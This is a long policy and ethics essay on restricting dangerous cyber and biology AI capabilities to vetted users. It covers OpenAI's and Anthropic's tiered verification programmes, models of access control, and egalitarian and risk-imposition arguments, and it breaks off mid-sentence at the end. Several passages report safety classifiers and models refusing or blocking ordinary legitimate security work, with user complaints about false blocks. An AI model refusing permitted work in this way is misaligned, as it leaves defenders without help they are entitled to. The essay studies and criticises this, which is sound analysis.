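# The Justice of Restricting Dangerous AI Capabilities to Vetted Users

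## What restricting an AI capability to vetted users means

AI developers and governments now reserve some abilities of AI models, especially in hacking and biology, for people and organisations that have shown who they are and why they need access. They do this because the text of a request may not reveal whether the person asking intends harm. For example, a hospital's security officer might ask a model to find flaws in the program that holds patient records, so that the hospital can repair them before anyone attacks. A thief who plans to lock the records and demand a ransom could type the same request, and a good answer would help either of them.

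OpenAI points out in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" could be part of a responsible repair or preparation for an attack. The company adds that restrictions aimed at attackers have long created friction for people working in good faith.

A dual-use capability is one that can be used both to protect and to harm. Restricted access is any arrangement that gives such a capability to some users and refuses it to others for safety reasons. A vetted user is a person or organisation that has gained access by passing checks on identity, affiliation or purpose.

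However the developer handles the two requests, its choice burdens someone. If it answers both, the risk falls on patients who may never have used an AI model. If it refuses both, the hospital goes without a tool that the thief may find elsewhere. Vetting users seems better than either, but it requires honest people to prove they are legitimate, and some of them will fail the check.

OpenAI trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as help with stealing credentials, and adds automated monitors that look for signs of suspicious activity. Such a monitor is called a safeguard classifier, a program that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. A classifier that sees only the text can't tell the hospital's security officer from the thief, so a lenient setting lets the thief through and a strict one blocks the officer. Anthropic chose a strict setting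 for the Claude models that it sells to everyone. According to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), their safeguards block most cybersecurity work, and the company is still trying to reduce the false alarms that interrupt ordinary secure coding. Vetting adds information about the user that the request lacks, and Anthropic loosens the classifiers for professionals who pass its checks.

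### Where the idea came from

Researchers worried about misuse used to ask mainly what to publish, such as the model, the code or a description of the method. Shevlane (2022) argued in *Structured Access* that this question was too narrow. A trained model is a file that people can copy and share, but it is also a tool that runs on a computer. A developer can let people use the tool in certain ways without giving them the file.

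Shevlane argues for lending on the grounds that know-how, meaning instructions for making or doing something, is harder than facts to divide into safe and dangerous parts. The holder of a medical record can share one part and conceal another, but anyone who knows enough to use a technology at all can use it for anything. Researchers at Microsoft met this difficulty when they released DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users either got nothing from it or found a substitute for the missing code online and could then use the full model.

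Lending an AI system requires two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. A developer can build them into the model or the access procedure. For example, to prevent a language model from being used for medical diagnosis, the developer might remove medical text from the training data, or vet users and refuse those who want a diagnosis. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from getting around these rules by retraining the model or building their own copy. Shevlane compared the arrangement to that of laboratories that print DNA to order, which screen orders and sell the DNA but keep the machine.

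A year later, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) set out the options for releasing a system on a six-level scale: fully closed, released in stages, hosted behind a simple interface, open to other programs through the cloud, downloadable, and fully open. More open releases let outsiders study and audit more of a system but give its maker less control over what they do with it. Solaiman traced the shift towards less open releases to 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and studied the possible harms between releases. After that, large companies increasingly kept their most powerful language models closed or limited access to them.

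The scale measures how much of a system the developer releases. Gating, or selecting who can use the system, is a separate choice that a developer can make at several levels of the scale. A company can gate a website or a download, though the effectiveness of gating differs greatly between the two.

### The range of release choices

Open-weight models are at the open end of the range. Anyone can download their parameters (the numbers fixed by training), so the developer keeps almost no control. Before publication, the developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can retrain it afterwards, and the developer can't monitor what they do or take the model back. Large models need hardware that few people own, which slows some users down, but the developer doesn't choose which ones. Limiting who may download the model hinders sharing a little, but recipients can still pass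 the file on. When Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, the parameters leaked twelve days after the hosted version opened. Official vetting may not cover open-weight models. In August, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported such an exemption.

Monitored general access keeps the model on the developer's servers and lets the public send it requests. The developer can log activity, limit how fast anyone can send requests, block individual requests and close accounts. It can also withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. Shevlane counted this among the main advantages of the cloud, because nobody can reliably forecast a technology's effects before release. But the developer often doesn't know who is behind an account, and it knows even less when another company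 resells the service. EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) that OpenAI would require its own approval for services that pass on direct access to its models.

Tiered access adds vetting to monitoring. An access tier is a level of permission with its own entry conditions and list of allowed uses. Anthropic's programme for security professionals has had three tiers since October 2026. The developer keeps every control it has over the general public, and it can also set conditions for a known person or organisation and remove their access if they break them. Because people share passwords and screens, the developer cannot be sure that the person it vetted is the one using the model, so more permission tends to come with more monitoring. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI warned customers for its most permissive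 models that it might limit "zero data retention", under which the company keeps no record of what a customer asks. A hospital with strict confidentiality duties could find that condition harder to meet than the identity check.

How strict the access tiers should be depends on how dangerous the capability is. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommends differential access, which means shaping who gets a capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* recommends actively promoting low-risk capabilities, managing the distribution of medium-risk ones, and applying "deny by default" to the most dangerous, though selected defenders still get access to these. Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos model to organisations that secure critical software, falls at the restrictive end of this range.

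Withholding goes further and keeps a model or capability from all outside users, for a time or indefinitely. The developer then controls every authorised use, and the remaining risks are theft and misuse by its own staff. But nobody else can examine the system, so outsiders must take the developer's word about how dangerous or useful it is, and may not even know that it exists. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This was a step towards withholding, though such a pause is complete withholding only if no selected partner has access in the meantime.

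### Capability, users and authority

People who argue about restricted access often conflate three questions: how capable a model may be, who may use it, and who decides. A person may accept the answer to one while rejecting the answer to another.

A developer can design versions of a model with different capabilities for different users. OpenAI made GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security tasks and can analyse compiled software without its source code. Verified defenders in the highest tiers could request this variant, while the general public got the regular model. OpenAI reasoned that risk "isn't defined by the model alone" but also depends on the user and the level of access.

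The release of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 showed that how dangerous a model's capabilities are and who has the authority to restrict it are separate questions. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* that, by the company's account, the model did not cross OpenAI's own risk threshold. Its capabilities alone therefore did not bar a wide release. OpenAI nonetheless confined the model to a small group of partners at the request of the Trump administration, which approved the members. OpenAI defended a phased release, citing uncertainty about what the model might do in combination with other tools. In the same announcement, it objected to the government's authority over access, saying that this kind of government process should not become the long-term default.

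Companies had largely decided who could use their AI models. By July, according to the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), officials were choosing which companies and agencies could use the newest ones, though a White House official denied that the government approves private releases. Restricting access does not require either arrangement. Shevlane expected the objection that restricted access would centralise power in technology companies, and answered that other bodies could make the decisions or governments could regulate them. The technical controls work the same way whoever decides, but other bodies would not necessarily decide better.

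### Safety and price

Most people who cannot use a leading model at full strength are kept out by its price, not by a security check. The two barriers look alike from outside but need different justifications. A developer that refuses someone on safety grounds is making a claim about what that person, or people it cannot tell apart from that person, would do with the model, while a seller that turns away someone who cannot pay makes no such claim. The barrier is usually a price if a larger payment would remove it, and a safety restriction if better evidence of identity or purpose would.

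Companies can have both commercial and safety reasons for restricting access. Shevlane acknowledged that OpenAI kept its GPT-3 models behind an approval process partly for commercial reasons and partly from fear of mass-produced disinformation. A company that stands to gain from restricting its model has a reason to judge the model dangerous. The danger may still be real, but the company's interest makes outside evidence of it more valuable. Applicants can also face more than one barrier. A volunteer who maintains free software might pass every identity check and still be unable to afford the computing time. Alongside its vetting pilot, OpenAI set aside $10 million in usage credits for defensive work, which helps with the price but does not help applicants who are refused during vetting.

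### What people mean by fair access

Suppose a developer can give forty organisations access to a new model. Its head of security selects them by calling former colleagues and happens to choose well, so small hospitals and water utilities get access alongside large banks. The result may have fairness of distribution, which depends on who ends up with the capability, what they need and what risk they pose. But the selection process was poor, because a hospital whose staff knew nobody at the company had no way to apply.

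The developer could instead publish a rule that any organisation with ten full-time security staff may join, apply it to everyone alike, and give reasons when it refuses. The procedure would then be fair in several respects, but it would still exclude every small rural hospital.

OpenAI has promised fair procedure, through "clear, objective criteria" such as identity verification, and fair distribution, by reaching legitimate users "large and small". These aims do not show how many small applicants got in. Less is known about the federal framework for early access to advanced models. The White House finished it in August 2026 without disclosing the document or the testing metrics, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found it still unpublished and its coverage unclear.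 Companies were eager to become "trusted partners", the organisations that receive early access under the framework, as The Information reported in *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*. An applicant who cannot read the criteria cannot tell whether officials have applied them correctly, even if every choice so far has been sensible.

Even if a developer distributes access fairly and follows a fair procedure, users could still object that they lack equal standing. If the company alone writes the rules, can change them overnight and is not accountable to anyone for refusals, a hospital seeking access depends on its goodwill, even if the company behaves kindly. Equal standing requires that those who ask for access have some say in the rules and some way to contest a decision. Solaiman observed that organisations that gate their systems continue to make critical decisions that concentrate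 power, and that the people whom AI affects most rarely work in large technology companies. Making a government the gatekeeper does not solve the problem by itself. The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which set up the trusted-partner framework, expressly creates no right that anyone could enforce in court against the United States.

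### How vetting became ordinary in 2026

Most of the dates up to early June come from announcements by the companies and the White House, and the later ones come from O'Brien, Wang, EconoTimes and Eadicicco.

- 5 February: OpenAI starts a pilot of Trusted Access for Cyber.
- April: Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos through Project Glasswing.
- 14 April: OpenAI adds access tiers and introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber.
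- 2 June: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- June: Anthropic takes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline to comply with a directive against their use by foreign nationals.
- 26 June: OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 Sol to partners that the administration has approved.
- 3 August: The White House announces that it has finalised the voluntary framework.
- 20 November: OpenAI's approval rule for services that pass on direct access takes effect.
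- 30 November: Anthropic announces a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

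## How vetting programmes admit, limit and remove users

OpenAI and Anthropic each run a programme that loosens the safeguards on their models for vetted security professionals. OpenAI's pilot, Trusted Access for Cyber, divided users into three groups in February 2026. General users kept the standard safeguards, individuals who passed an automated identity check had fewer requests blocked, and a limited set of invited organisations could use more permissive models. In April, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber and announced that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named seventeen companies that had signed up. Eight were banks or investment firms, and none was a hospital or a utility.

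Anthropic began more narrowly. In April about 40 organisations were getting its Mythos model, all through Project Glasswing, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). A separate Cyber Verification Program offered a single level of access to the Opus and Sonnet models. In October Anthropic replaced both with one three-tier programme. OpenAI had already moved its vetted access into two tiers of its Daybreak programme, Blue and Red, in August. Many defenders had been getting high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

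### From a blocked request to an application

Suppose the hospital's security officer has patched a newly published flaw in a web component and wants a program that exploits the flaw, so that she can check on a test server that the patch works. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to a request like hers. The standard GPT-5.5 gave either a warning with a link to the vetting programme or a refusal, along with an offer to write a scanner for affected versions. For a vetted user, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on, but still refused to try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for trying the exploit on a live website and tested the tool on a practice server.

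Either a safeguard classifier or the model's own training can block a user's request, and Daybreak Blue mainly removes the classifier's blocks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or linking several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red users can get, completed 95.0%. Blue therefore barely helps with offensive work of this kind. The test doesn't measure how much Blue helps with the routine defensive tasks OpenAI recommends it for.

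The classifier may also block work that should not require vetting. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* reported more than 30 complaints in April 2026 about blocks on seemingly harmless content, including material from a security course. Some users who already had an exemption found that the system did not recognise it when they accessed the model through their own software. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* says that a block is not in itself evidence of a violation. But a person whose harmless request is repeatedly blocked may end up submitting identity documents to get it answered.

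### Proof of identity, affiliation and purpose

The officer can apply for herself or for the hospital. The choice matters because both companies confine individual applicants to the lowest tier.

An individual who applies to OpenAI must be at least 18, pay for a subscription, and protect their account with a physical security key, a small device used to sign in. OpenAI checks these conditions before identity verification begins. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, noted that the company Persona processes the photograph of the applicant's government ID. Anthropic also requires individuals to have a paid plan. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, they need a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie.

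If she applies to Anthropic on the hospital's behalf, an administrator of its account must submit a single application with the hospital's legal name, address and business registration number. The hospital must also attest that it has certain security controls. For the lowest tier, it must use multi-factor authentication and replace access keys at least every seven days. Anthropic will tighten both requirements on 15 December.

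The middle tier, for teams that test systems by attacking them, requires much more. An in-house team has to show that its organisation runs a serious security programme, for example with a current certificate or a bug bounty that has run for at least a year. The team must also name its leader and provide evidence of its skill, such as professional certifications, public research or a redacted test report. An outside testing firm can qualify with a single recognised credential, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without one can apply if it has been registered for a year, advertises its services, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

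Purpose is harder to verify than identity. On OpenAI's form for organisations, *Request Daybreak Access*, applicants must first state whether they are a government body or work for one, and must provide information about their professional use. Anthropic asks what the team does and how it will use Claude. In-house attack teams must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Neither company can see whether that person exists and agreed. An applicant can sign a false statement, but the signature gives the company clear grounds to remove them if it discovers the lie.

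Honest applicants can fail for technical reasons. In the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user who had held access since April said they could not turn on the required account security with a work email address. OpenAI's support staff suggested a personal account. The user opened one and passed the identity check, but was then told that their identity "couldn't be verified" or the account was ineligible.

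### Review and assignment to a tier

OpenAI decides whom to admit based on identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor favours people whose work protects many others, which makes sense if places are limited. But it is vague, although OpenAI had promised clear, objective criteria. A security officer at a small hospital can't tell how much they would have to strengthen the ecosystem to qualify.

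In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page listed five factors that could lead to a refusal: work outside the programme's defensive purpose, an identity Anthropic could not confirm, a legal environment in which someone might divert the capability or compel access to it, customers who are mainly military, intelligence or law-enforcement bodies, and failure to meet a tier's requirements. The current version omits the list but gives more detail about the evidence for each tier.

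Anthropic aims to decide on applications for its lowest tier within two days and for the middle tier within two weeks, although high demand is slowing those reviews. It sets no target for the highest tier, where it works with the US government to examine every organisation. Applicants who ask for a higher tier but qualify for a lower one get the lower one while they wait.

The three tiers allow different work:

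- Defense Access covers incident response, the analysis of malicious software, and checking whether a suspected flaw is real. It's open to individuals and organisations.
- Red Team Access adds authorised break-in tests and the development of exploits, for up to 75 approved users in an organisation.
- Specialized Access covers attacks on the most critical systems, such as power grids, flight operating systems and transfers between banks, for up to 25 users. Running such a system doesn't by itself qualify an organisation.

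In July, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* prohibited uses with little or no defensive value, such as writing ransomware, for everyone, but let vetted defenders unlock high-risk dual uses, such as exploiting a flaw. At every tier, the current rules forbid mass destruction of data, extortion, physical damage, denial-of-service attacks, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent.

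Even after approval, staff at an organisation such as a hospital usually have no access until its administrator assigns them the new permission, so the employer does part of the vetting. Mistakes in assigning permissions can also affect colleagues. On Anthropic's developer platform, if an organisation exceeds its seat limit in either of the two higher tiers, every team there loses access until it is back within the limit.

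### Monitoring and removal

Both companies continue to monitor users after approving them. By default, Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data, and its staff review alerts from automated monitors. It restricts the programme on Amazon's Bedrock cloud service because Bedrock does not yet support that human review. Vetted users may still have requests blocked. OpenAI warns that its systems can slow a request, refuse it or send it to a different model if it looks offensive or too ambiguous.

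A user can lose access for misuse or for no longer meeting the entry conditions. Anthropic may warn a user it suspects of breaking its rules, or slow, suspend or terminate the user's account. It also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw vetted access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. At OpenAI, individuals can lose approval by switching off the account protection or removing their only qualifying key.

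In August, some OpenAI users lost valid approvals through the company's mistake and had nobody to ask for them back. They reported on the 19th, in the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, that their approvals had vanished without notice. A reply on behalf of the company blamed a technical issue and told them to verify again. Several did so and were rejected, and one was locked out after a third attempt. OpenAI has since acknowledged its error and apologised, but it still treats the affected users as new applicants with no guarantee of approval. The thread doesn't show how many people this happened to.

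OpenAI's support staff cannot override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI does have an appeal form for people whose whole account it has deactivated, so they have more ways to object than applicants it has refused. In July, Anthropic had an appeal form for its vetting programme and acknowledged that it would sometimes turn away eligible applicants. Anthropic now tells them to apply again after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. The wait is short, but reapplying helps only if the applicant can guess what was missing.

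### The two programmes compared

| | OpenAI: Daybreak | Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults on an eligible paid plan for Blue; approved organisations only for Red; not available in every region | Individuals on a paid plan for Defense; organisations only for Red Team and Specialized |
| Evidence asked | Government ID and a hardware key for individuals; organisational details and intended use for organisations | Government ID for individuals; business registration and security controls for organisations; proof of skill and a security programme for higher tiers |
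| Uses unlocked | Blue: analysing malicious software, checking flaws, responding to incidents. Red: break-in tests and exploit development | Defense: similar to Blue. Red Team: similar to Red. Specialized: tests of the most critical systems |
| Newest models | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol with fewer refusals for Red only; GPT-6 Cyber after a further approval | Mythos 5.2 in every tier |
| Appeal | Another attempt if the system offers one; support staff can't change the result | New application after seven days; a contact form for failed identity checks |
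| Published criteria | Exact account conditions for individuals; general factors for the decision itself | Detailed lists of evidence by tier and type of applicant, with no guarantee of approval |

The contact form for failed identity checks comes from Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*.

The row on the newest models matters most to independent researchers. OpenAI gives Blue users its latest general models with the same safeguards that apply to everyone else, and individuals can't apply for Red. A researcher who has passed every check therefore gets fewer refusals only on certain older models, such as GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI says it is working to extend the looser safeguards for Astra to Blue. Anthropic lets individuals use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work, though subscribers on its Pro plan must buy extra usage credits. Neither programme lets individuals apply for the access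 meant for writing exploits.

### Two designs for matching access to danger

In the differential access framework from IAPS, a developer first scores its model's skill in several areas of hacking, using a scale from the UK's AI Security Institute that runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). The highest score becomes the model's overall rating, so a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another is rated 5. The developer then sets a goal, such as reducing flaws in widely used free software, and rates possible defenders on maturity, which is how well they can use and protect the capability, and criticality, which is how much others depend on them.

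The ratings help the developer choose between promoting, managing and denying access:

- Under *promote access*, the developer releases a capability openly or helps chosen defenders to adopt it, for example with money or early access. It gives up most oversight in return.
- Under *manage access*, different users get different permissions. In the framework's example, large software makers and security vendors get a model with minimal safeguards. Smaller vendors and researchers may develop a demonstration exploit, but get no detailed plan for attacking a particular target. Everyone else gets the standard model.
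- *Deny by default* applies to capabilities that could, for instance, give a small criminal group the power of a state. The operator might keep the system in very few hands and use it to run simulated attacks for other organisations.

Both Daybreak and Anthropic's programme mostly resemble managed access. The framework is useful because it covers what defenders need as well as what attackers might do. It works less well for organisations like the small hospital, which matter a great deal but may lack the staff to use a powerful model safely. IAPS acknowledges that tiers can widen the gap between rich and poor defenders, and suggests favouring suppliers whose work protects many customers. The scoring also has a weakness, because it uses skill as a stand-in for risk. A model that scores 5 adds less danger if attackers already have a similar one.

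Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, sort systems by a stricter rule. Their first tier is for learning and is open to anyone, even anonymously. The second is for research and development, with identity checks and monitoring that increase with capability. The third holds the most powerful systems, which only vetted organisations may use for approved purposes. Four axes each point to a tier:

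- Capability, which developers can estimate from training compute, general tests and, most importantly, tests of dangerous skills.
- Autonomy, on a scale from 0, where the system only answers prompts, to 4, where it can acquire resources or change its own deployment.
- The consequences of failure in the field where people use it, such as aviation or biological design.
- Its declared use and demonstrated safety.

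The system goes into the highest tier that any axis indicates, or T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S).

Suppose a program teaches hospital staff about security by finding and repairing flaws on a practice network overnight. Tests place its hacking skill below the frontier, which indicates tier 2 for capability. It works for hours with authority to act on other machines, which is level 3 on the autonomy scale and indicates tier 3. The assessor puts the consequences at tier 2 because the practice network holds no patthe records of patients. The declared use is education, which indicates tier 1. The highest score sets the tier, so the result is max(2, 3, 2, 1) = 3. An average would give 2 and hide the risk from the program's autonomy.

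The maker could now add a human checkpoint before each stage of the plan, which would lower the system's autonomy to level 2. An assessor might place that level in tier 2, and the whole system would then drop to tier 2. But if testers find that users can remove its safeguards, Toh and Jain would allow the regulator to move the system up a tier until the maker supplies better evidence.

Taking the maximum prevents a harmless label from offsetting a dangerous ability, but it also allows one mistaken rating to restrict a system. If each of the four axes had an independent 10% chance of wrongly indicating tier 3, a system that belonged in tier 2 would end up in tier 3 about 34% of the time. Much therefore depends on who does the rating. OpenAI and Anthropic now mostly judge their own models and applicants, whereas Toh and Jain want independent bodies to certify the tiers. Toh and Jain concede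 that the tests are still immature and that restricting the top tier concentrates capability in fewer hands. Their rule classifies systems but doesn't specify which organisations should pass the vetting for tier 3.

### Why firms prefer organisations

Enterprise-only access restricts a capability to organisations with a business account. Red and the upper two Anthropic tiers work this way, as does a product that Anthropic opened in August. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes this product, which lets Enterprise customers scan their own code with Mythos 5. Customers choose the code and receive a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested repairs, but they can't give the model instructions. Anthropic reasons that direct access carries the greatest danger because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards harm,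 while someone who receives only a repair has much less to misuse.

That argument supports fixed outputs, but it doesn't explain why the customer must be an enterprise. This is partly because organisations leave more evidence to check. A registered company has an address, an audit certificate and perhaps years of published work, while an individual may have little beyond an ID card. An organisation can also take on duties that an individual can't easily perform. For the higher tiers, Anthropic requires organisations to attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. A named officer must sign off before a firm uses vetted access to serve its own customers. If something goes wrong, the developer then knows whom to hold to the agreement, and the firm could lose its business. Toh and Jain also rely on contracts and institutions for accountability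 in their top tier.

An organisation with a contract can still be unsafe, because seventy-five approved users offer more chances for a stolen password or a disloyal employee than one researcher does. Enterprise customers also bring in revenue, which gives a developer a commercial reason to judge them more trustworthy. OpenAI states that a purchase alone doesn't guarantee access to Daybreak, which limits how far money can replace vetting. However, both companies still require individuals to pay before they can apply.

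Some smaller defenders may get the benefits through an intermediary. Anthropic lets approved security firms use Claude on a client's systems if the firms' own staff run the model and review the results before handing them over. OpenAI selects partners to build Daybreak into products for their customers. The small hospital could hire such a firm without passing any vetting itself. The firm would find and repair the flaws in the hospital's systems for a fee, but the hospital's security officer still could not ask the model her own questions.

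## Moral arguments for and against unequal access

If a bank's security team can use a model that a hospital's security officer can't get, the officer may fairly ask why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025), egalitarians treat departures from equality as suspect. Many people who wouldn't call themselves egalitarians accept the weaker principle that anyone who gives a capability to some people and refuses it to others owes those refused a reason.

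### The presumption of equal access

This presumption allows unequal shares when people differ in relevant ways. Gosepath's *The Principles and the Presumption of Equality* starts from Aristotle's idea of proportional equality, under which shares should match those differences. Children and adults need different amounts of food, so unequal portions can respect their equal claim to enough. The presumption applies when nobody can point to such a difference. If no child can give a good reason for a larger slice of cake, the parent should cut equal slices. The burden of proof lies with the person who wants unequal treatment, just as it lies with the prosecutor in a criminal trial.

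Gosepath derives the presumption of equality from two premises. Justice requires impartial consideration of everyone's claims, which rules out arbitrary shares. Treating people as moral equals requires rules that all of them could reasonably agree to. A person who gets less can therefore demand a reason, and if there isn't one, only equal shares leave nobody with a complaint. Drawing lots avoids the problem only if everyone agreed to it. Otherwise the loser can still ask why the result should bind them.

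*Presumption of Equality as a Requirement of Fairness* (2011) offers a different defence of equal treatment, which is that when we can't tell people apart, it minimises both the expected unfairness and the worst possible unfairness. Whether this holds depends on how we measure unfairness. Suppose a developer has 100 hours of model time for two hospitals. One has a fair claim to all of it and the other to none, but the developer doesn't know which. Giving all the hours to one hospital is either exactly right or wrong by 200 hours in total, so the expected error is 100. An equal split is wrong by 50 hours for each hospital, which also totals 100, so it is better only in the worst case. But if large errors are disproportionately unfair, we might square each error before adding. The equal split then has the lower expected total, at 5,000 compared with 10,000.

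The presumption may not cover AI models. Gosepath applies it to goods that a society distributes publicly, and a company can reply that its model is private property. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) argues that AI is becoming essential for education, work, healthcare and civic life, and that selectively restricting access lacks moral justification. If AI is that important, the company's reply looks weaker. But the paper mostly describes commercial restrictions, such as subscription prices and dividing markets by region. Its argument supports a presumption of equal access but doesn't show that danger could never override it.

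We must also ask what people should have equally, since two things can only be equal in some respect, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its entry on equality. Equal access to a hacking tool may leave people with very unequal protection from hackers. Toh and Jain propose tiers that narrow access as danger grows, but they also warn against locking down low-risk systems because of worries about the most powerful ones. A defender of the presumption can accept such tiers, provided the danger is real and restricting access reduces it.

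### The claim not to bear serious risk

One argument for restriction starts from the people whom an attack would hurt:

1. People have a claim that others not expose them to a serious risk of harm without a good enough reason.
2. Giving a dangerous capability to everyone exposes third parties, such as hospital patients, to such a risk.
3. The extra benefit of giving it to everyone, rather than to vetted users only, isn't large enough to justify the extra risk.
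4. The developer may therefore restrict the capability, and perhaps must.

The first premise is hard to defend because an absolute right against risk would forbid almost everything, including driving to the shops, which puts pedestrians at some risk. Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, argues that this problem seems to defeat such a right unless someone can say how much risk is too much. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, pointed out that setting a limit by multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity doesn't fit the natural-rights tradition, in which stealing even a penny violates someone's rights. That tradition has no minimum harm from which to calculate the limit.

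McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, accepts the right but denies that it is absolute. You may take a little of an absent neighbour's medicine if you need it to save your life, but you owe them compensation. Infringing a right is permissible when the resulting good sufficiently outweighs the burden on the right-holder. McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by multiplying harm by probability, so a 10% chance of a 10-unit harm counts the same as a 1% chance of a 100-unit harm. Small risks therefore need much less justification than large ones.

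The third premise depends on whether we add up small risks. Suppose an open release raised the chance of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of ten million patients. An ordinary benefit might justify so small a risk to any one patient, but we should expect about 100 additional deaths. Nozick noticed that many acts can be dangerous together even when the risk from each is too small to worry anyone, and that banning all of them would be too strict. A developer can solve this problem more easily than individual drivers can, because it makes a single decision about all its users, while no driver controls the total risk.

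The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson is stricter, holding that a person's right not to be exposed to risk gives way only when the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Pedestrians accept some danger from cars and get ambulances and deliveries in return. A patient who never uses AI benefits from an open release only if someone, such as the hospital, uses the model on their behalf. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* adds that a rational decision-maker should allow for experts' mistakes. Even a developer's confident estimate of its model's danger may be too high or too low.

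In *Imposing Risk* (2017), John Oberdiek asks why a risk should wrong someone who never comes to harm. According to Simons's (2018) Jotwell review, *The Morality of Risking*, Oberdiek answers that the risk takes away safe options, as a hidden trap makes a path unsafe to walk on. Simons doubts this because if a surgeon leaves a sponge in a patient that could kill at any time, whatever the patient does, the wrong seems to lie in the danger of death and not in lost options. Simons's view also seems right for hospital patients who can't protect their records by behaving differently. Oberdiek is more helpful on evidence. He judges a risk by what a reasonable person would discover after investigating carefully, so a developer can't excuse a release on the grounds that it hadn't tested the model.

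The second premise has a gap, because a criminal has to act before anyone gets hurt. The developer foresees the crime but doesn't intend it, and McCarthy accepts that the difference between foreseeing and intending may matter. The security officer herself poses almost no risk to the patients. The patients' claim is against careless release, and if the developer could tell her from the thief, it would have no reason to refuse her.

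### What people without access would have to gain

John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that social and economic inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the people who have least. This is his difference principle. Applied to restricted access, the argument runs:

1. An inequality is just if those who have least do better under it than under any alternative.
2. They do better when only vetted users have the capability.
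3. Restricting it to vetted users is therefore just.

Rawls made his difference principle subject to other requirements, including equal basic liberties and a fair chance to compete for advantaged positions. A programme that people can enter only through personal contacts would deny outsiders that fair chance, even if they gained from it. He also designed the principle for a society's main institutions, not for each company's choice of customers. It fits AI access better when governments help to select the users, or when people depend on the capability as they do on electricity.

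The people with least are not the same group as the people without access. A well-paid independent researcher may lack access, while the poorest patients of a rural hospital have never wanted it. To see what the principle requires, consider hypothetical scores from 0 to 100 for how safe a small hospital and a large bank would be from attack.

| Arrangement | Small hospital | Large bank |
|---|---|---|
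| Nobody has the capability | 50 | 60 |
| Everyone has it | 40 | 70 |
| Only the bank has it, and it protects only itself | 45 | 80 |
| Vetted defenders have it and repair shared software | 60 | 80 |
| The same, plus a funded service for small organisations | 70 | 75 |

The difference principle favours the last arrangement, even though the bank does slightly worse than in the one above it. Restricted access can also leave the hospital worse off than if nobody had the capability, for example because attackers turn from the well-defended bank to easier targets. Restricted access satisfies the principle only if vetted users repair things that outsiders rely on, the repairs reach those people before attackers do, and no available alternative would serve them better.

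Outsiders can also lose benefits unrelated to security. The Wire's *Who Gets the Good AI Model* points out that Anthropic's June release passed some biology questions to an older, weaker model. The company did not recommend the new model for professional biology research or drug development. If such limits delay a treatment, the people waiting for it may include the poorest.

### Licensing people before they act

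LaFollette (1980), in *Licensing Parents*, argued that the state should license parents. One can reject that proposal and still learn from the general account of licensing on which he based it:

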